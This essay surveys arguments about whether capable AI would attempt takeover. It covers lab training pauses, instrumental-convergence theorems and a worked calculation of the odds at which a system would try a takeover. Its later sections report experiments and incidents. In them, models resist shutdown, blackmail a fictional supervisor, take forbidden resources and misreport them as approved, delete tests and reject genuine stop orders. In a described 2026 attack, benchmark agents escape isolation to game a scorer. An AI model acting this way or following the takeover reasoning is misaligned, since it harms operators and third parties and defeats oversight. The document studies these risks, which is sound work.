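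*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would otherwise have begun. In a filing on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. *Same Song, New Ticker* accepts that some delay probably happened, because false statements in such a filing carry legal risk. But Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work and may continue during the 14-day wait. Investors didn't seem to see the delay as a serious cost. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though some funds had to buy them that day because the shares were joining a stock index.

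Anthropic continued to release new models during this period, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but it has held others back. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei said the company withheld Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead, and it has delayed the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

A company can withhold a model more easily than it can withdraw one that people already use, because customers haven't built their businesses around a product they have never had. Users may object even to losing a flattering chatbot, as the protests over GPT-4o showed. None of the pauses in 2026 tested whether a company would switch off a model that hospitals, banks or government departments needed every day, or whether those customers would accept it.

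### How long could companies hold back?

The pauses were also much shorter than some people think necessary. Anthropic's minimum delay is about a quarter of the six months requested in the 2023 letter, and it applies to only one company. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If each six-week delay set a company back by six weeks, a company with a three-month lead could therefore delay about twice before a competitor caught up. If all US companies slowed down together, they could delay for perhaps a year before Chinese models caught up.

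In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, that making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. If so, the United States probably couldn't slow down for that long without China. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, so that governments have time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei wants to slow down but calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Cotra expected much the same pressure. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds that Anthropic increases this pressure, because its own race to superintelligence encourages others to race.

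Companies now say openly that they need to cooperate. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. On 30 November, Amodei called for laws that would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved correspondingly. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how much more intelligent than people a system may become. The limits would rise as safety methods and human capabilities improved. They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

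OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

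Perplexity also doesn't measure access, which can differ between copies of the same model. An agreement based only on such a measure would limit something close to intelligence but let companies connect the permitted models to whatever they liked.

Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic recognising the danger. In Cotra's scenario, the company Magma could sincerely make the same promise and still deploy its AI, Alex, because Alex would pass every safety test.

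## Why would a capable system attempt a takeover?

An AI system that could seize power would still have to choose to do it. In 2019 the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American that people greatly overestimate the risk of an accidental takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce that drive "any more than horns do". Steven Pinker raises a similar objection in *Enlightenment Now*, distinguishing skill at reaching goals from having any particular goal.

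Defenders of the instrumental-goal argument can accept all of this and reply that a system could seek power for the sake of some other goal, without any drive to dominate. Pace's *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces an online exchange about the article in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave this reply as a small mathematical model. In the model, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Somebody nearby has a small chance of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that would switch that person off first. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, and it needs no hatred or survival instinct to choose that plan. If the chance of a switch-off is 1 percent, pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 99 to 100 percent, and nothing in the robot's reward counts against doing so.

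Russell called this a simple mathematical observation, and within his model he is right. But the model assigns no penalty to pressing the button. If harming a person carried a penalty of 5 percent of the coffee's value, the robot's best plan would be to leave the button alone, because pressing it gains only 1 percent.

LeCun mostly answered that developers would include such a penalty. He thought they would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. He also thought they would be incompetent if they had no way to add more safeguards later, much as education and laws shape people. Finally, he pointed out that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee.

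That is true of coffee, but many commercial goals have no such end point. Another participant gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would never finish. Adding safeguards later could also be harder than LeCun suggests, because one of Bostrom's convergent goals is keeping one's present goals. A system that expected a new safeguard to reduce its profits would have a reason to prevent the change. So LeCun and Zador are right that intelligence brings no drive to dominate, but a goal combined with an easy way to remove an obstacle can have the same effect. Russell's model can't show how often real systems would be in that position.

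### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
3. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

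In defining instrumental convergence, Bostrom infers from the claim that things like power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals (Goal Realization) that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them (Goal Pursuit). Thorstad objects that this doesn't follow, because agents have several goals and gaining power requires sacrifices. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow makes the same point about money. Being a billionaire might help him get what he wants, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth.

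Catastrophic Goal Pursuit needs a further argument, because an agent that seeks some power may not seek enough to rule the world. Most people want a salary, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few try to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing.

Defenders usually try to fill this gap by appealing to misalignment. They argue that developers will deploy systems whose goals differ from what people want, and that such systems would probably pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but safe. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values some other goal so highly that reaching it outweighs everything people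 would lose.

Russell imagines a system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives every living person tumours to test millions of compounds at once. Experiments have produced much milder failures. One agent, rewarded for seeing few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

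Thorstad thinks these agents were too simple to be much evidence about a system that understands ordinary language. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours. It answered that it would not, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

The answer is good evidence that a language model can work out what people mean by an instruction. It is much weaker evidence about what a model would do, since a system can describe decent behaviour without being inclined to behave that way, and Thorstad accepts that a system planning to disempower humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. He concludes that nobody has given a strong enough argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. That is a good reason not to be confident of disaster, but a developer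 about to release a powerful system would also need positive evidence that it was safe.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to replace these informal arguments with proofs. Thorstad concentrates on *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's power in state s is:

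Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most total reward the agent could collect from state s onwards. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the formula subtracts because power concerns the future. Power is therefore how well the agent could do from its present state, averaged over all the goals it might have, weighted by their probability.

Turner and colleagues prove that a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power under "most" reward functions, and that moving towards such a state tends to be the best choice. They count reward functions by taking a set of rewards and swapping them between the states. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in one of two other states, and the three rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so staying on is better in the other four.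 With 99 other states, shutdown would be best in 1 percent of the assignments.

They infer from such results that these agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, if able. They also conjecture that the agents would accumulate resources to everyone else's detriment.

Thorstad objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. The claim about resources, which comes closer to a takeover, is conjectured but not proved. The theorems also define power as being well placed to reach one's goals, and an agent could want that kind of power to save the whales. Gallow adds that disempowering people might close off options, because it would leave the agent with fewer others to deal with.

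Thorstad also asks what would happen if the designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to enter it. Defenders can accept this, in which case the danger has an easy remedy. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are much the same and treat it like shutdown. But then the number of available states is a poor guide to what agents will choose, and the argument that they would avoid shutdown relied on that number.

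Thorstad's deepest objection is that an agent acts on the values it has. An agent that values shutdown above everything else will shut down, however many rearrangements of its values would favour staying on. Those rearrangements matter only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad uses himself as an example. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Each further crime he could commit, such as blackmailing or murdering her, greatly increases the number of rearrangements in which he would be a criminal, but doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

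Carlsmith reports a similar objection from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that isn't a reason to expect a particular car to fail, because engineers don't arrange the parts at random. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers have enough control over their systems' goals for the comparison to apply. The theorems make Goal Realization precise, but they can't settle that question because their model doesn't include training.

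### Five factors in the decision

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith asks when an attempted takeover would be a rational choice for a system, given everything it cares about. The question arises only for a system that plans far enough ahead and whose plans drive its behaviour. A language model might be able to write an excellent plan without using such plans to choose its words. And a system that has to deliver coffee within five minutes has no reason to attempt a takeover that would take longer.

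Once these conditions hold, five factors determine the choice. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, an essay from 2025, Carlsmith illustrates a later version of the framework with an employee who is deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system. The comparison works like this:

| Factor | The employee | An AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction without takeover | How good her life is if she doesn't steal | How much it values its best benign alternative |
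| Ambition | How much she wants the money | How much it values the world it would control afterwards |
| Inhibition | How much she minds stealing | How much it minds the deception, hacking or killing required |
| Chance of success | Whether she expects to get away with it | Whether it expects to win |
| Aversion to failure | How much she fears dismissal and prison | How much it minds the results of a failed attempt |

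An employer can influence nearly all of these factors. Higher pay makes honesty more satisfying, and better security lowers the chance of success. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", which shapes what an AI system cares about, from "option control", which shapes what it can do. He thinks researchers focus too much on extremes, such as a system that would be safe with unlimited power or restrictions that would hold against the worst possible motives. People prevent crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and few would rely on either method alone.

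### How likely would success have to be?

Carlsmith treats the choice roughly as a comparison of expected values, so the five factors fit into a short calculation. Let S be the value that a system places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means. Let F be the value of a failed attempt, B the value of the best benign alternative, and p the system's own estimate of its chance of success. On average, an attempt is worth pS + (1 − p)F, so the system prefers it when

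pS + (1 − p)F > B

Moving the terms in F gives p(S − F) > B − F. If success is better than failure, so that S is greater than F, the condition becomes

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

The values in this table are invented, but they show how much each factor can matter.

| System | S | F | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one paperclip and probably has it | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | Over 99% |
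| Ambitious | 100 | 0 | 10 | Over 10% |
| Ambitious, with large lawful gains available | 100 | 0 | 60 | Over 60% |
| Ambitious, with strong inhibitions | 5 | 0 | 10 | No chance is high enough |
| Ambitious, with a strong aversion to failure | 100 | −100 | 10 | Over 55% |

The first row is a version of Carlsmith's paperclip example, in which only near certainty of success would justify the risk. The ambitious system would gain ten times as much from taking over as from not doing so, so it would try even with a low chance of success. If it could get more by lawful means, it would be more cautious, even though it wanted control of the world as much as before. Strong inhibitions cut the value of success from 100 to 5, which is less than the system can get without a takeover, so it would decline even a takeover that was certain to work.

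The calculation shows that a system's willingness to attempt a takeover depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed. A system with the goals in the second row would not make an attempt if it put its chances at 5 percent, but would at 15 percent, even if its goals stayed the same. Its chances might have risen because its operators gave it wider access or because it got better at hacking.

An argument that assumes takeover would be easy also assumes much of the motive. As the chance of success approaches 100 percent, the value of failure stops mattering and the condition reduces to S > B. Even a slight advantage in having taken over is then enough, so Carlsmith says this case needs only a very weak form of instrumental convergence. Ease doesn't supply the whole motive, though, because S must still be greater than B after subtracting the inhibitions.

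Estimating the risk of a takeover by multiplying separate probabilities can give the wrong answer if systems that could succeed are more likely to try. Suppose 20 percent of future systems could take over the world and 20 percent would be disposed to try. If the two were unrelated, 4 percent of systems would both try and succeed. If the same 20 percent were in both groups, the figure would be 20 percent. Obstacles that make a takeover harder also give a system less reason to attempt one, so good security can protect people even if nobody ever attacks it.

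A system would decide whether to attempt a takeover based on its own estimate of its chance of success, which might be wrong. An overconfident system could make an attempt that was almost certain to fail, and people would then learn about its goals with much less harm than a successful takeover would cause.

Whether any system will face such good odds is uncertain. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI capabilities rose very quickly. But slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to improve security and monitor the superintelligence. This protection would depend on the weaker systems' goals. Carlsmith thinks the situation would look dire if they joined the superintelligence, or if each stopped working for people at the same time.

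### When power is close to absolute

The philosopher Christian Tarsney reaches a similar result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) without assuming, as Turner's model does, that an agent collects rewards from state to state. His agent follows a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, he treats them as random, with each outcome equally likely to be its favourite. He rules out only an agent that values all outcomes equally. He defines power as the range of probabilities over outcomes that the agent could bring about.

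If one position lets an agent do everything another allows and more, an agent picked at random is more likely than not to choose it. If the position expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it. Survival nearly always has an advantage of this kind, because a surviving agent can either do nothing, like a destroyed one, or do something else.

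But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent will tend to prefer. His proof compares two options, illustrated here with ten possible outcomes. An agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. Which option gives the agent more power depends on its goal. If it would be content with anything except one disaster, it does best to eliminate the disaster. An agent that cares about only one outcome does better with the second option, which gives that outcome a 25 percent chance instead of 11 percent.

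Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, avoids this problem. For an agent that maximises expected value, it is at least as good as any other position, whatever the agent's goals. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, so most such agents would be tempted by it unless they already had very good prospects (a high B in the calculation above) or stood to lose a great deal by trying (a low F). He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what an AI system would do in a world where many powerful parties hold each other in check, as governments and companies do now.

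Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He also notes that one agent's power doesn't have to come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza, and each would accept whatever toppings any other suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

### Power over what?

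Levinstein and Rushing contrast two kinds of power. Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including other people's actions. Goal robust power is the kind that taxi money gives a traveller whose bus might break down. They add a third kind, goal agnostic power, which helps to show what the theorems leave out. An agent has it if an observer who doesn't know what the agent wants would still expect the agent to get it.

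The US president has more control over resources than anybody else, but the office is useful only for some goals. Most people would happily accept ten million dollars, but many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president. The job would distract someone who wants to play professional baseball. A great mathematician would make a small effort to get the ten million, but she might not give up a large part of her life to earn it.

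Turner's theorems measure power as an average over many possible goals, which makes it goal-agnostic. An actual system has particular goals, so it has reason to seek goal-robust power. A forecast of takeover must also show that seeking this power leads to control of resources, and Levinstein and Rushing think that step depends on what the system wants and the means available to it.

A system's non-cognitive endowment, meaning what it has apart from its intelligence, can affect whether it would attempt a takeover, as well as whether it would succeed. Suppose two systems have the same intelligence and the same goals, but one controls a fleet of robots, while the other has only an internet connection and relies on people for physical work. The second system is less likely to win and has more to lose by starting a fight, so the first might attempt a takeover that the second would reject.

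Levinstein and Rushing also describe circumstances in which a takeover might be among a system's best options. The system might need huge quantities of a material that people need too, or regard people as a threat to its survival. Such a threat lowers the value of doing nothing. If the system expects people to shut it down anyway, and a failed attempt would lead to the same result, then B equals F and the threshold falls to zero, so even a tiny chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile. An off switch therefore lowers a system's chances of success but can also give it a reason to try, unless its goals make shutdown acceptable.

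### Does the danger lie in the plans?

Some defenders of the argument hope to avoid the question of motive. In 2023, Rob Bensinger asked readers to imagine choosing at random from all the plans that would achieve some extremely ambitious technical goal, such as running a working copy of a human brain on a computer. He thinks carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone. On this view, the danger comes from the task and depends little on what kind of system does the planning.

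Turner, whose theorems Thorstad criticises, now rejects this view. In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argues that a prediction of dangerous behaviour always involves an assumption about how a system selects its plans. He calls the way it selects them its "psychology", which covers its goals, rules of thumb and anything else that affects what it does next. The world determines which plans are possible and how well each would work, but not which one the system selects.

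Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve the goal and 990 of them would kill people. A system that picked one at random would pick a deadly plan 99 percent of the time. A system that rejected every deadly plan would choose from the other ten, which might lower its chance of success. Turner calls this reduction the "alignment tax". If the best deadly plan had a 90 percent chance of working and the best safe one had 60 percent, the tax would be 30 percentage points. Even if we knew the size of the tax, which is a fact about the world, we would also need to understand the system's psychology to predict whether it would accept the lower chance of success.

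One commenter replies with an example from physics. If somebody slides a door across the opening between two equal containers of gas, it will almost never trap more than 55 percent of the particles on one side, because hardly any arrangement of the particles is that uneven. In principle, a machine could track each particle and move the door at the right moments to make the split uneven, but counting arrangements still explains the usual result. If AI developers have as little control over how their systems choose plans as the person at the door has over the gas, counting the plans could be a good guide after all. The commenter claims only that Turner hasn't ruled out that developers have so little control.

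Turner does not rule out a weaker version of Bensinger's claim: training a system very hard for success might by default produce one that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. This is a conjecture about training, so it does depend on the system's psychology, and experiments could provide evidence for or against it.

### Getting rich lawfully

Working within the law might be a very attractive alternative to a takeover. In the discussion under *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the researcher Matthew Barnett argues that even an AI that didn't share human values could usually do better that way. It could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and spend the income on whatever it valued, such as an enormous number of paperclips.

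A violent takeover, by comparison, would destroy things the winner wanted to keep, and everybody who stood to lose would resist, including other AI systems with goals of their own. An AI system that lost might be shut down for good. Barnett thinks a future war for control of the world would more likely have humans and AI systems on each side than all the AI systems against all the humans. He also argues that different values don't have to lead to disempowerment, since he disagrees with nearly everyone on Earth about what matters and they haven't disempowered him.

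Another participant objected that Barnett was only saying takeover would be difficult. Barnett answered that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth it. If an AI calculated that a takeover would leave it one paperclip worse off, it wouldn't attempt one, however sure it was of winning.

The rarity of takeover attempts by people is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Hardly anyone has a realistic chance of taking over the world, so we can't tell from this what people would do with a 95 percent chance. Most people also have inhibitions about violence, which an AI might lack.

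Barnett's lawful route also requires people to make new laws. An AI system can't get rich by selling its work if its owner keeps the money. People could raise the value of B by letting such systems keep some of what they earn, but they might have to give up a great deal. In the calculation above, with S at 100 and F at 0, a system with a 95 percent chance of winning would need a lawful alternative worth at least 95. If it wanted the same land, energy and materials that people need, they would have to hand over most of what it could seize in a takeover. They would give up little only if the system wanted something they could easily spare, such as one of Jupiter's moons.

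Lawful gains could be dangerous in themselves. The participant who challenged Barnett imagined AI systems that persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution from robot factories, which then copy themselves across the ocean floor until the seas boil. Barnett considered this unlawful because it involved bribes, and violent because somebody would surely try to stop it. His opponent replied that lobbying could replace the bribes. Barnett concedes that his argument doesn't cover a future in which people peacefully and voluntarily hand control to AI systems over time. It therefore can't rebut the worry about gradual disempowerment.

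### What if the lawful option is worth almost nothing?

One commenter on Carlsmith's essay expects a misaligned AI to value its best benign alternative at "very close to zero", because its values would barely overlap with human ones. He also doubts that people could credibly promise it a share of the future in return for cooperation. If B is 1 and the other values stay at 100 and 0, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the system would attempt a takeover at any chance of success above that.

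A system that shares no values with people may still get much of what it wants without a takeover. If it cares only about the digits of pi, for example, people might build it many computers for reasons of their own. How the lawful option compares with a takeover also depends on how fast the system's satisfaction grows as it gets more. Suppose a system that cares only about paperclips could make a million lawfully and a trillion after a takeover. If it values every paperclip equally, the lawful option is worth a millionth as much as a successful takeover, so a chance of success just above one in a million would be enough. If it values each tenfold increase equally, the lawful option is worth 6 and the takeover 12, so the system would need a better than even chance of success.

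A system with a low threshold wouldn't necessarily act as soon as it passed that threshold. Suppose it could try now with a 5 percent chance of success, or wait a year and have a 50 percent chance. It would wait if it expected to be running next year with the same goals. If it expected its developer to replace it next month, it would have a reason to try now. The same commenter predicts that such systems would choose plans that look harmless while tilting the odds in their favour.

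## What do tests and incidents show about will?

Nobody can work out from a system's intelligence how good its odds would have to be before it attempted a takeover. Researchers have instead watched what AI systems do when a forbidden option would help them, and in July 2026 some systems took such options on the live internet. News coverage often calls all of this AI "going rogue", which merges three kinds of behaviour:

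- Cheating is doing an assigned task by forbidden means, such as deleting a test that a program keeps failing.
- Instrumental seeking is trying to gain access or resources, or to keep running, because that helps with the task.
- Seeking power over people is trying to gain lasting control over them or over things they need.

A takeover requires a system that seeks power over people. When a system seeks something as a means to its goal, this supports the claim Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, but not the stronger claim he describes about pursuing power to the point of catastrophe. Cheating shows only that a system will break some rules to succeed.

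### Models that worked on after a shutdown warning

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. As Thorstad (2026) describes the set-up in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, a model had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through it learned that the next time it ran the command, a script would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

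This was instrumental seeking, since the models kept themselves running while they had problems left to solve. Thorstad doesn't find it surprising, because the models had been given a task and nothing suggested that shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if this interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 percent. Its resistance fell to 2 percent when the prompt put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

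Researchers at Google DeepMind then looked for the cause of the resistance. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning showed a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal, and that the model stopped resisting when the prompt gave shutdown priority. Thorstad reports that three leading models also stopped resisting when the researchers explained that the shutdown was meant to wipe the models out and replace them with a more capable system. A model that valued survival for its own sake would have had more reason to resist after hearing that.

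A defender of the instrumental-goal argument can reply that a model doesn't need a survival instinct to dodge a shutdown script and finish its maths, any more than Omohundro's chess robot needs one, and this seems right. But the re-test suggests that these models generally put a clear order to stop ahead of the task, and that sort of inhibition would make a takeover unattractive to them.

Thorstad points out, however, that no model could have caused significant harm, that there was only one kind of task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model. He is therefore reluctant to draw conclusions about systems that could cause a catastrophe. His caution applies to reassuring conclusions too, because operators of a real system may not find the right wording before they need to stop it.

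### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's 2025 study of "agentic misalignment", by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, gave the model a stronger reason to resist. In the best-known experiment, as Thorstad describes it, Claude 4 could read fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut the system down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Anthropic's researchers also found that explicit safety warnings in the prompts didn't reliably stop such behaviour.

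Claude was trying to keep running, so this too was instrumental seeking. It comes closer to seeking power over people than anything in the maths experiment, because Claude tried to coerce its supervisor. But Claude made the threat only to keep running, and did not try to control the supervisor in any other way.

It is hard to tell whether the model's threat reflected a real tendency or role-play. The emails supplied a deadline and a secret that could be used against the one person who mattered, as in a thriller, and the model might simply have continued the story. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) lists the difficulty of separating role-play from real tendencies as a general problem with safety tests. It also notes that the agentic-misalignment results changed when researchers altered whether the model appeared to be in a test. If the model was role-playing,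 the experiment is weaker evidence of a stable disposition, but a model with a real email account could still harm a real supervisor by playing the same part.

### Ordinary work with a forbidden shortcut

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues avoided dramatic scenarios in their tests. They gave ten models seven kinds of routine computer work, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that the rules usually forbade. One task was to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without approval. In another, a model could interfere with the controls that were about to shut down its machine. The prompt never suggested the shortcut, so the model had to find it among the files and tools.

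The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Most cases involved taking resources or interfering with maintenance and shutdown controls, so they count as instrumental seeking. Some models also cheated by misreporting what they had done, such as calling an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved".

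By running every task in eight versions, Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues could see which circumstances mattered:

| Change to the task | Effect on shortcut use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Blocking the official route | +15.7 |
| Permitting the shortcut | +6.2 |
| Making the rules vague | +4.8 |
| Making success critical | 0.0 |
| Adding existential stakes to critical ones | −0.5 |
| Making a permitted shortcut useless | −7.6 |

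The models used the shortcut more when it helped, as the idea of instrumental goals predicts. Raising the stakes made no difference, although a system that weighed gains against risks should break more rules when success matters more. This is weak evidence that the models don't weigh the two, because they used the shortcut in only 4 of 210 baseline attempts and the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

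In 74 of the 83 cases confirmed by a closer review, the model tried the official route first. When that route was blocked, one model, GLM-5.1, took 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 faced the same obstacle, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 blocked attempts, but in only 4 of 18 when given a reminder of the rules or an approved way to report the problem. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

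*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and looked for unneeded privileges, hoarded resources and attempts to avoid shutdown. Across 2,800 tasks, an AI judge flagged 51 cases of this "power-seeking", and human reviewers agreed with 40. After that correction, the rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's rate partly reflected its tendency to start tasks nobody had yet assigned. Despite the name, these cases show instrumental seeking at most, because the models had no people to overpower.

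Azarm and colleagues also warned some models that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70 percent of their tests. A strong survival drive should have made power-seeking more common, but the rate was 1 percent under that threat alone and 2 percent without it. Claude Opus 4.6 responded to the warning by going back to repair earlier failures, and it stated openly that it was doing so to stay above 70 percent.

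The models' responses to orders to stop were more worrying. Partway through some runs, they received a security alert telling them to abandon their work, with a code that proved it was genuine. Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70 percent of these alerts as attempted fraud, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 percent of runs. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately from power-seeking, but in effect it is a form of shutdown resistance. The models said they were acting for security reasons, and a good administrator should be suspicious of strange orders, but a system that wrongly distrusts its operators could be as hard to stop as one that wants to keep running.

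Some models cheated more than others. GPT-5.2 deleted a test script after struggling for 15 turns, and GPT-5 mini built a fake program that gave the answers the tests expected. Grok 4 Fast cheated least, largely because it gave up after four or five turns and never looked at the tests. Power-seeking also rose with the number of turns, from 1 percent of tasks that took up to five turns to 8.7 percent of those that took 16 to 20. Both benchmarks used short tasks, so they may be weak evidence of how a model would behave if it kept trying for days.

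### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to an internal research model tested with reduced safeguards. The model was similar in scale to OpenAI's public model GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to achieve. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts.

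OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be exploited in the specified way, so many agents had an impossible task. Those agents began looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet, but it gave them access to a shared internal store of software packages, where they found they could leave messages. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They gained internet access through another organisation's computing environment, then ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and reached private databases and code. By 13 July they also had administrator rights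 over OpenAI's package store, though Wijk and colleagues don't know whether the agents used those rights.

The agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark would score their work. They had worked out the hidden codes within hours, but believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes they already had. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 cited information about the scorer among their reasons, and 66 showed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. An AI system produced these classifications, and the investigators didn't check them in detail.

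The agents therefore aimed to cheat, and they pursued instrumental goals on a large scale to do so. None of the motives that Wijk and colleagues describe amounts to seeking power over people. When one agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent complied.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' transcripts and found many acknowledging that the attack was outside their task, so innocent confusion doesn't explain the attack either. One agent reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, so it should continue. In July, before that review, Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the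 attack, more than 90 percent joined. The investigators found only three to six that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

The agents' treatment of their own survival is also hard to reconcile with the usual claim that agents will try to preserve themselves. Some ran experiments that could end their runs or make them fail, so that other agents could learn from the results. Bostrom had suggested that a program that can be copied need not care about any particular copy. However, these agents often believed they had already lost their chance of passing, and one OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases.

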